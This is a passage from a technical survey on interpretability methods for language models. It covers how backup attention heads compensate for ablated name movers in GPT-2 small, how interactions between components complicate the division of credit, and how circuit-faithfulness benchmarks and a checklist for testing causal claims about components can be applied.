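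*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* finds circuits without any trained replacement. Its method, ACC++, searches a single forward pass for the low-dimensional signals that caused a head to attend to a particular pair of tokens, and builds the circuit from the components that supplied them. Like Unpack, it credits earlier components for their effect on which position a head attends to. The drawback is that the resulting credit has no single natural scale, since part of it is for content, measured in logits, and part is for attention scores. Weighting the two against each other requires a rule like the equal thirds in Unpack.

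## Finding backups and dividing credit that components share

Methods that carry credit back through the clean run correctly assign none to an idle backup, because it contributed nothing to that run. But a researcher who wants to disable a behaviour also needs to know which components would take over, and finding them requires runs with several components removed at once. Removing two components together often does more or less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, and it isn't obvious how much of the difference to assign to each component.

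### Why the intact model can hide a backup

In the small model with a switching backup, B writes 4 only when A's output falls below 1. In the clean run B writes nothing, its gradient is zero, and zeroing it has no effect, all of which is also true of a component that never does anything.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this observation into a proof. The proof covers any score based on three facts about a single component in the intact model: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the component alone. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary components (the ones that normally do the job) are present and 0 when they are gone. Let $b$ be a backup and $n$ an irrelevant component, both with an activation of 1, and let the logits be

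$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w$$

Here $w$ is the push toward the right answer, $a_b$ is the backup's activation, and $z_{\text{base}}$ is everything else. Component $n$ doesn't appear in the formula.

While the primary components are present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $a_b$. Zeroing $b$ therefore changes nothing, and the derivative, $(1-q)\,w$, is zero. Component $n$ has the same activation as $b$, and its derivative and effect are also zero, so every score of this kind must be equal for the two. Once the primary components are gone, the bracket reduces to $a_b$. Zeroing $b$ now removes $w$, while zeroing $n$ still changes nothing.

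The proof assumes that the backup is completely dormant and doesn't cover scores that compare components with one another. Real backups can leave traces in the intact model that such comparisons detect.

### The backup heads in the IOI task

On the IOI prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, GPT-2 small had an average gap of 2.57 logits between the right and wrong names. The three name movers directly contributed 2.52 logits of that gap, yet zeroing all three lowered it by only 0.28. Wang and colleagues had identified eight backups for these heads, and removing both groups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single effects.

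| Heads zeroed | Single drops added up | Drop when zeroed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Zeroing the backups thus costs 0.30 logits while the name movers are in place and 1.02 once they are gone.

The backups are only part of the explanation. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. Some of the second gain probably comes from heads that suppress "Mary" and had less to suppress. Both gains also include the effect of rescaling by the final normalisation.

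The backups take over gradually. As the researchers scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, the average drop in the metric from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 logits. These even increases fit the claim that the backups oppose the name movers in proportion all along, although an average over eight heads and many prompts could also hide abrupt switches in individual cases.

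The eight backup heads do not all behave alike, either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replaced heads' outputs with outputs from sentences containing unrelated names. Three of the backups had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. When the name movers were not working, the effect of head 2 in layer 10 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, as expected of a backup, and head 2 in layer 11 went from lowering the gap by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight by their direct effects after a knockout, which may be why some of them show no growth in total effect.

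### Conditional co-ablation

The remedy in *Conditional Co-Ablation* is to measure every candidate twice, with the primary components present and with them removed:

1. Choose a primary set $S$. Run the model normally and store the logits $z_0$ and the probabilities $p_0$.
2. Zero each candidate $u$ alone and record the change in the logits, $\delta_u = z_0 - z_{u}$.
3. Zero all of $S$ together and store the new logits, $z_S$.
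4. For each candidate, zero $S$ and $u$ together and record the further change, $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup u}$.
5. Score each candidate by how much the size of its effect grew, $\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$, and rank the candidates from the largest growth to the smallest.

The size of a change $v$ is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the clean probabilities and averaged over prompts:

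$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t p_0(t)\,(v_t - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_0(t)\,v_t$$

Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift that all logits share. The method requires neither a correct answer nor gradients. With 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the clean run, or about six seconds on one GPU. For Llama-3.1-8B, it takes six minutes.

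The subtraction in step 5 keeps generally important components from ranking above the backups. In the switching model, B's effect on the metric grows from 0 to 4 when A is removed, so B ranks high. In the counterweight model, zeroing B changes the metric by 3 while A is present and not at all once A is gone, so B ranks low. But a growing effect doesn't prove that a component switches on, because the effect of a component that always opposes A in proportion can grow too.

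### How well the ranking works

The main measure of success is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Co-ablation scored 0.941 on the IOI backups, while ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603. A version of AtP*, the best of the attribution methods applied to the intact model, scored 0.665.

That comparison somewhat favors co-ablation, because the researchers specified in advance which heads were the name movers. With the same information, ranking heads only by their effect after the removal scored 0.758, while ranking them by the difference between their AtP* scores before and after the removal scored 0.938. The gain therefore comes mostly from comparing the two states, and the choice of effect measure matters much less. Methods that use only the intact model can also score higher than 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely the size of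 their output varied with that of the name movers scored 0.93 without any ablation.

The ranking is less accurate at the top than the overall score suggests. Four of the eight backups were among the first eight heads, and six were among the first twenty.

The result depends on removing the right heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the output. When they used these as the primary set, the score fell to about 0.40, which is worse than chance. Leaving out some of the name movers did no harm, and using just one still gave 0.94. Adding unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the score to 0.92 with one such head and to 0.74 with four.

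To test whether the selected heads do the repairing, the researchers removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their clean outputs. This lowered the gap by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But a large drop doesn't show that a method has found the right heads, because the eight heads chosen by co-variation with the name movers gave a drop of 1.97.

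The researchers also tested the circuit, the set of heads that is supposed to explain the behaviour. They averaged out every head outside it, then checked whether removing the name movers changed the gap by as much as it did in the full model. Without backups in the circuit, the two changes differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the top eight heads from co-ablation reduced this incompleteness to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. Adding the top eight heads ranked only by their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, although just one of them was a documented backup, so a circuit can evidently respond much as the full model does even with the wrong heads in it.

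The evidence from other models is weaker. For eight models from six families, the researchers used four induction heads as the primary set and let each method pick ten more. They measured how much zeroing all fourteen hurt each model's ability to continue repeated sequences. Co-ablation's choices did more damage than random ones in every model, and 6.70 times as much on average across families. But AtP*, which ignores the primary set when it scores heads, averaged 6.86 times the random damage. In another test with four kinds of primary head, the growth scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

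The largest practical limit is that the analyst must supply the primary set. Direct shares can help, because a component with a large share and a small total effect is a good candidate. In one check, the researchers considered heads that attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy names, and the three with the largest direct contributions were the three name movers. This check relied on knowing what such heads do in the IOI task, the only setting where the researchers had documented backups to test against.

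### Interaction terms

Co-ablation finds heads whose importance depends on other heads, but it doesn't divide the joint effect among them. The first step is to separate out what no single removal accounts for. Write $D(T)$ for the drop in the metric when a researcher ablates the set $T$ together. The interaction between two components is

$$I_{AB} = D(AB) - D(A) - D(B)$$

For the name movers and backups, treated as two groups, it is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits. Larger sets need inclusion and exclusion, which adds and subtracts the drops for every subset so that each interaction counts only what smaller sets leave unexplained:

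$$I_T = \sum_{R\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,D(R)$$

Adding up the terms for all the subsets of a set gives back its joint drop exactly. The trouble is their number, which is already 2,047 for eleven heads. Co-ablation avoids the count because a candidate's change in effect, once $S$ is gone, equals the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$:

$$\big[D(S\cup u) - D(S)\big] - D(u) = \sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subseteq S} I_{R\cup u}$$

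The separate terms stay unknown, and some may cancel.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. They suggest a check that takes little compute, which is to ablate a group of components together and compare the result with the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. A difference proves that some of the components interact, though not which ones, and they may interact even if the two match, because their interactions can cancel.

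The sign of an interaction is weak evidence about the mechanism. The interaction is positive for both the switching backup (+4) and the counterweight (+3), where zeroing A lowers the metric by 1, zeroing B raises it by 3, and zeroing both lowers it by 1. It is −6 in the relay, where B can do nothing without A.

Interactions between large groups of heads can make a bigger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit gap between the correct and wrong names by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The other 118 heads added 1.44 logits to the gap when the circuit was intact, but subtracted 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had been replaced.

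The same paper shows that a single head's score can contain a large interaction with the rest of the model. Removing head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, from the clean run lowered the gap by 0.29 logits. Inserting its clean output into a run on the sentence with unrelated names raised the gap by 2.58 logits. The two measurements would agree if everything after the head were linear. They also agree more closely when the two prompts are similar. Across all heads, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 when the prompts differed only by swapped names and 0.51 when the names were unrelated.

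Heads and MLPs also interact, including across layers. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) zeroed one head and one MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, separately and together, on three pairs of IOI prompts. The relative sizes of the interaction were 0.124, 0.327 and 0.066. The head and the MLP were in different layers in every case, and the signs of their single effects didn't reliably predict the sign of the interaction.

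In small transformers trained on an artificial task, Khemais also split interactions into a part within each layer and a remainder between layers. The median total was 0.30 logits, but the median remainder was 0.59, because the two parts often partly cancelled. Checking only the MLP that directly follows an ablated head would therefore miss much of the interaction.

### Dividing a joint effect

Some purposes call for one number per component, and then a rule has to divide the interactions. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this by imagining that the researcher removes the components one after another. Each component's share is the drop at its turn, averaged over all possible orders. This amounts to dividing every interaction equally among its members:

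$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\ni i} \frac{I_T}{|T|}$$

The shares add up to the drop in the metric when the components are ablated together. Computing them exactly requires measuring every subset of the components, so methods for networks, such as Neuron Shapley from 2020, estimate the average from a sample.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fit a linear model instead. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates a random 5 or 10 percent of all components, records the metric, and repeats this many thousands of times. A linear regression then finds the component weights that best predict the metric from which components were left intact. For an image classifier with 82,944 components, they used 200,000 random ablations.

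In Shah and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, these weights predicted the results of new random ablations better than single ablations did. They acknowledge that a linear model is formally wrong for a network with many interactions. They also stress that ablation shifts activations away from their usual values rather than truly removing a component, and that the weights describe the effect of that shift.

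The switching backup shows how far the rules can differ. The metric is 5 in the clean run, 5 without A, 5 without B and 1 without both, so there are 4 units to divide:

| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to the pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each wrote in the clean run | 4 | 0 | – | 4 |
| Drop when zeroed alone | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Interaction terms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | – | 4 |
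| Linear fit, each ablated 10% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |
| Linear fit, each ablated 50% of the time | 2 | 2 | – | 4 |

The Shapley value averages each component's effect over the two possible orders of ablation. Ablating the first component doesn't change the metric, and ablating the second changes it by 4, so each component's average is 2. In the linear fit, ablating A matters only in runs where B is also ablated. If B is ablated in 10 percent of the runs, the average effect of ablating A is 0.4.

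Both components are missing in only 1 percent of those runs, so a linear model can predict nearly all of them well without accounting for the backup. Good predictions on random ablations are therefore no evidence that a transformer lacks backups.

Only the first row correctly shows which component produced the metric. The Shapley value gives an idle component half the credit because it averages over runs that never took place. That is reasonable for measuring how much the model relies on each component under all kinds of damage, which is a different question. The same problem occurs in the counterweight model, where A wrote 4 and B wrote −3, but their Shapley values are 2.5 and −1.5.

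### Searching for a set

A researcher who wants to change a behaviour may need only the group of components with the largest joint effect, not each component's share of the credit. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) search for such groups in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. Trying every group is impossible, so they give each component a coefficient between 0 (its normal output) and 1 (its output on an altered prompt) and adjust all the coefficients by gradient descent. A penalty that grows during the search drives most coefficients to 0 and the rest to 1.

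They tested this on gender bias, measured by how far swapping in attention weights from a prompt with the opposite pronoun shifts the model between stereotypical and other continuations. In GPT-2 medium, they chose 10 percent of the heads in three ways:

| Method | Joint effect | Time for the full search (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with the largest single effects | 0.191 | 2.8 |
| Adding the best remaining head each time | 0.208 | 357.3 |
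| Gradient search | 0.203 | 1.6 |

The heads with the largest single effects were thus not quite the best group. The gradient search came close to the slow step-by-step method in a small fraction of the time. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the gradient search did worse than choosing the heads with the largest single effects. The heads it found had a joint effect of 0.366 on the same test, against 0.450 for those with the largest single effects.

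When Yan and colleagues searched over heads and individual MLP neurons together, the search selected almost only neurons, which were far more numerous and had a stronger combined effect. They solved this by treating each layer's neurons as one component. In LLaMA-13B, on a task that requires tracking variables, the search then selected eight heads and two MLPs.

The method needs careful tuning and can settle on a group that isn't the best one. Because it selects for the largest change in the metric, it may choose components whose replacement merely disrupts the model. A backup qualifies only if the group also includes the component that the backup would replace.

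### When one share per component is the wrong answer

Giving each component a single share of the metric works well for describing what each one wrote in the clean run, because those contributions add up when the normalisation divisor is held fixed. But single shares describe poorly what a behaviour depends on when interactions between components are as large as their individual effects.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, give an extreme example. Three inputs are each 0 or 1 at random, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing only two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output. Some standard scores for pairs of inputs are zero, as if the inputs did not interact, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus a quarter.

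Shapley values don't show that all three inputs are needed either. Knowing all three reduces the expected error by one half, so each input gets one sixth. Three independent inputs that each reduced the error by one sixth would get the same shares, even though losing one of them would remove only a third of the benefit, while losing one of the original three removes all of it.

Aghilar and colleagues therefore report a range for each component. They took ten heads from the IOI circuit, ran all 1,024 combinations of intact and mean-ablated heads, and recorded how much restoring each head changed the gap. Restoring head 6 of layer 8, which helps steer the name movers away from "John", always increased the gap, by 0.32 to 1.82 logits depending on which other heads were intact. Restoring head 6 of layer 9, a name mover, changed the gap by between −1.21 and +0.19 logits, possibly because a name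 mover sometimes copies the wrong name when the steering heads are ablated. An average would hide this dependence on other heads and make the name mover look mildly harmful or nearly irrelevant.

Running every combination of ablations is feasible for ten heads but not for a whole model. A practical compromise is to choose a few candidates by their direct shares, add any backups that co-ablation finds, and report the metric for each combination of that small group. For A and B, the metric is 5 with neither ablated, 5 with only A ablated, 5 with only B ablated, and 1 with both ablated. The report should also include what each wrote in the clean run, which was 4 for A and 0 for B.

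## Checking a claim about the source

A component's direct and total effects together narrow down what it does, but most combinations fit more than one explanation. The comparison is valid only if both effects are measured with the same metric, prompts and replacement value. "High" and "low" are relative to other components of the same type, since even a randomly chosen head usually has some effect.

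| Direct effect | Total effect | What the pattern suggests | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About as high | The component supplies part of the metric, and little makes up for its loss | Repeat on new prompts, with an average instead of zeros |
| High | Low | Compensation | Freeze the final divisor, then compare later components' shares with and without the component |
| Low | High | A relay, or damage from an unnatural input | Hold the suspected later component at its clean output, then repeat with a genuine activation as the replacement |
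| Low | Low | Irrelevance, redundancy or a dormant backup | Ablate the component together with others |
| Negative | Negative | A counterweight | Weaken the earlier component in steps and see whether the opposition shrinks with it |

A relay requires two tests, one to check whether A's effect passes through B and one to check whether B uses information about the prompt from A. In the relay model, zeroing A lowers the metric from 7 to 1. If the researcher zeroes A but holds B at its clean output of 6, the metric stays at 7, so the whole effect passed through B. The result would be the same if zeroing A had merely made B malfunction by giving it an input unlike any in training. Replacing A's output with its average helps distinguish these cases. If the metric then stays near 7, B depended on a constant input from A, not on information about the prompt.

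When both effects are low, a claim that a head is irrelevant is always provisional, because joint tests cover only the combinations someone tries. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, before counting larger groups.

Two negative effects don't prove that a component responds to anything. A head that writes −3 on every prompt has the same two effects as the counterweight B, which writes −3 only because A writes 4.

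### Scores that come from ablations

A researcher who can't run all these tests may trust a method because it scored well in a published comparison. Most such scores come from removing components and watching the output, so compensation affects them too. Edin and colleagues, who argue that self-repair hides importance from ablation, judge their own method by two measures of this kind:

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m - m(\text{top } i \text{ removed})}{m}, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m - m(\text{bottom } i \text{ removed})}{m}$$

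Comprehensiveness removes the highest-ranked items first, so a good ranking gives a high value. Sufficiency removes the lowest-ranked items first, so a good ranking gives a low value. For components inside the model, Edin and colleagues calculated both measures one layer at a time, replacing each removed component with the layer's average.

Cumulative removal eventually removes a backup too, but a problem remains, as the model with a switching backup shows. In that model, A writes 4, the rest writes 1, and B writes only when A is missing.

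| Ranking, highest first | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A, rest, B (by what each wrote) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B, rest, A (the reverse) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A, B, rest | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The correct ranking and its reverse get the same scores because A and B are interchangeable under every complete removal. No score built only from such removals can distinguish the active component from the idle one. Comprehensiveness even scores a ranking better if it puts the idle B above the rest of the network.

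Tests of circuits share the problem. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes the usual final check: ablate every component outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. The *MIB* benchmark turns this into a curve. If $m_k$ is the logit gap when only the top $k$ components compute normally and all others take their values from an altered prompt, then

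$$F(k) = \frac{m_k - m_0}{m_{\text{all}} - m_0}$$

and a method's main score is the area under $F$ as the share of intact components grows from almost none to all. A ranking that matched the full model at every size would score about 1.

Scores can go well above 1, because leaving out components that oppose the right answer makes the gap larger than it is in the intact model. A circuit that exaggerates a behaviour can therefore score higher than one that reproduces it. When Jantsch and colleagues restored components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in order of rank on IOI prompts, the probability of the right name rose above 140 percent of its reference level, then fell as they restored the opposing components.

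### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, take the logical next step and train a ranking to do well on this kind of test. Their method gives every component a score, initially zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output mixed, according to its weight, with its output on an altered prompt.
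4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model better preserves its original answer.

Because $k$ varies during training, the method produces a single ordering in which each larger circuit contains all the smaller ones. A version that ranks connections between components leads the *MIB* leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This is strong evidence that the method finds sets that preserve an answer under swaps, but much weaker evidence about what each component contributed, because the training objective and the benchmark use the same intervention and the same logit gap. A score of 5.6 also means that the partial circuits exaggerate the gap several times over.

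Arora and colleagues acknowledge that values above 1 at some sizes can hide poor results at others. They also note that a random ordering scores about 0.25 because the circuit eventually includes everything. They therefore add a measure called compactness, which counts how often the right answer still beats the alternative and gives small circuits more weight.

The ranking of methods depends on the replacement value. With swaps, Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that needs less compute, had higher compactness than AttnLRP on all ten tasks where the components were heads and MLPs. When Arora and colleagues trained and scored the methods again with zeros, AttnLRP did much better than Expected Gradients. Matryoshka attribution did well in both settings, but it had learned a separate ranking for each. Zeros and swaps measure contributions from different reference points,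 so the reversal doesn't show which method is right.

Zeros also made the results less stable. For several arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier study had listed important neurons in one MLP. With swaps and suitable settings, Matryoshka attribution ranked these neurons very highly under either of two training algorithms. With zeros, its success varied by task, and on a task about months only one of the two algorithms found many of the neurons.

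The direction of the test also matters. Arora and colleagues compared two kinds of training. One keeps the top components and replaces the others, while the second replaces the top components. Each did better when the evaluation made the same kind of replacement.

Matryoshka attribution and AttnLRP rank head 6 of layer 9, a name mover in the IOI circuit, highly. Expected Gradients, integrated gradients and swapping one component at a time put it near the bottom. Aghilar and colleagues had found that restoring this head could help or hurt depending on which other heads were intact, so a method's ranking may depend on which states of the network it samples.

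Head 2 of layer 11 is a documented backup, yet the methods consistently rank it very low. This doesn't necessarily contradict its role, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the head lowers the gap while the name movers work and raises it when they don't. A benchmark that restores the strongest name movers first will mostly test this head under conditions where it lowers the gap.

### Necessity under zeros and averages

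Whole circuits are less sensitive to the choice between zeros and averages. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five open models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10 percent of heads and MLPs. The task's circuit consisted of the components that they selected on at least half of the prompts. They then measured

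$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without a matched random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

where the random set contains as many heads and as many MLPs as the circuit. They built the circuits with two attribution methods. EAP-IG relies on integrated gradients, and RelP on relevance propagation.

| Circuits of heads and MLPs | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, averages | Extra damage to own task, zeros | Extra damage to own task, averages |
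|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |

Across all task-circuit pairs, the accuracy drops from zero-ablation and mean-ablation had a correlation of 0.97. This makes it unlikely that these circuits seem necessary only because the ablation inserted zeros. The correlation doesn't show whether later layers compensate for the ablation, because they can do so under both methods. The circuits are also large, and a difference between the methods that matters for one head may disappear when tens of components are ablated at once.

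The last two columns of the table compare how much a task is damaged by ablating its own circuit and by ablating another task's. With EAP-IG the difference is close to zero, so a component that is necessary for IOI may be necessary for nearly everything. The main exception was addition, where ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95 percent of its accuracy, compared with 25 percent on other tasks.

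Circuits made of single MLP neurons were far more specific, with 29.4 points of extra damage under zero-ablation for EAP-IG, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The shared neurons covered a median of only 3.9 percent of each prompt's own circuit, compared with 88.6 percent for heads and MLPs.

This variation can make a necessary mechanism look unnecessary. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the residual stream as a small number of active features. Ablating the 256 features shared across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ between prompts.

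The attribution method mattered more than the replacement value. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23 percent of their combined components, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56 percent.

Two circuits can differ without either being wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that a network can contain several circuits that reproduce its behaviour without error, and that their number grows dramatically with model size. In its own experiments, controlled changes to the prompts led the search to structurally different circuits that did the same job. If a set of components reproduces the behaviour, that supports the claim that the set can produce it, but doesn't establish that this set alone produced it in the clean run.

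### Models with a known mechanism

An independent check needs a model whose mechanism researchers know before they ablate anything. The compiler Tracr provides one by translating a short program into transformer weights. But most weights and activations in compiled models are zero, and no component carries overlapping signals, so a method that works on a compiled model may fail on a trained one.

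In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train transformers to implement a given circuit. During training, they take a component's value from another prompt, insert it both in the network and at the corresponding place in the program, and penalise the network if the two outputs differ. Components outside the intended circuit can still contribute to the output, so they also swap values in those components and penalise any change in the output.

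The collection contains 86 small models, 85 built from Tracr programs and one for a simplified IOI task. On 16 of them, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tested how well five methods could distinguish connections in the circuit from those outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly, possibly because networks trained to a perfect score have very small gradients.

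ACDC's success doesn't show that ablation is reliable in ordinary models. If a later layer restored the output after a swap inside the circuit, the network's output would differ from the program's, and training would penalise the difference. These models therefore test whether a method can find a mechanism when little or nothing compensates for its loss. The IOI model's circuit has duplicate token heads, intermediate heads and name movers, but no backup heads or heads that suppress names.

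Whether ablation identifies the known circuit also depends on the replacement value. When components' values were replaced with averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they were replaced with zeros, other components did too. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues say that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, though it also fits the view that zero-ablation is unreliable. The training rule may explain the difference. It requires a component outside the circuit to have no effect when its value comes from another prompt, but allows it to supply a constant that the model needs. Zero-ablation removes that constant, while replacing the value with an average preserves it.

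The models are tiny and each performs one task, so a method that works on them may not work on a large language model, although failure on them is a bad sign. A harder benchmark would build backup and counterweight components into the program and test whether a method attributes to each component what it wrote.

For a large model, a more practical check is a positive control, which means running the method on a pathway that other evidence has already established. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used one when testing whether a cue in the prompt that influences a model's answer also influences the model's explanation of that answer. At a single position in the explanation, the top 24 components recovered the cue's effect 2.42 times as well as random ones, which looked like a localised mechanism. But when the study scored the established pathway from cue to answer over a full sequence instead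 of one position, the attribution no longer localised it. A high-scoring set can consist of components that matter for almost anything, so finding one doesn't show that any of its components carries the cue.

### A checklist

1. Write down the metric, the prompts and the exact intervention. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices: the size of the components, whether to ablate components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to ablate a clean run or restore an ablated one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Each of the published studies that it compares differs from all the others in at least one. This step supports no claim yet, but without it nobody can compare the later results.
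2. Read the component's share from the clean run at the component boundary, and check that all the shares add up to the metric. Repeat on prompts with a different right answer, in case the component pushes the same way regardless. A large share supports "supplies the metric directly".
3. Ablate the component alone, with matched controls and a metric that has room to move, using both zeros and averages. A reliable drop supports "needed" for these prompts. To claim "needed for this task in particular", run the same ablation on other tasks. A drop near zero supports only "not needed while everything else is in place".
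4. Subtract the total effect from the direct effect, using the same replacement for both, and repeat with the final divisor frozen. What remains positive supports "later components make up for its loss".
5. Test the route through a later component B in two ways. Ablate the component while holding B at its clean output, and separately remove the component only from what B reads. If the drop shrinks in the first test and appears in the second, the claim "acts through B" is justified. If only one test succeeds, other routes probably interact with this one.
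6. Ablate a candidate backup with the original component present and again with it absent, then repeat with unrelated components in the original's place. If the candidate supports the metric much more only when the right component is missing, this justifies "has a backup". Saying that the backup was idle before also requires weakening the original in steps.
7. Run the whole procedure on a known pathway. If it fails there, a negative result in the new case means little, and a positive one needs other evidence.

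### Applying it to the name movers

On the IOI prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, GPT-2 small's three name movers clearly pass the test for "supplies the metric directly", since together they write nearly the whole logit gap, but they fail the test for "needed" because zeroing all three removes only about a tenth of it. Zeroing the eight documented backups as well still leaves about half of the gap, so even all eleven heads together aren't strictly needed for a positive gap.

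"Acts through B" therefore fits the duplicate token heads and the intermediate heads better than the name movers, for which it is not the main explanation. The name movers do strongly affect the later copy-suppression head, but that head suppresses the correct name. Holding its output at the clean value while removing the name movers would measure how much of the apparent recovery comes from weaker suppression.

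The evidence also supports the claim that the name movers, as a group, have a backup, because removing them exposes the documented backups and removing matched unrelated heads doesn't. The easiest way to find candidate backups is to compare each head's direct contribution before and after the removal. This method separated the documented backups from other heads with a score of 0.971, against 0.941 for co-ablation, but it had an advantage because Wang and colleagues had originally identified the backups in much the same way.

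It is still unsettled whether these heads switch on or oppose the name movers all along, and the answer may differ from head to head. The claims also apply to the three name movers as a group. Head 6 of layer 9 would need its own tests with different combinations of the other heads intact, because its measured effect and rank vary widely.
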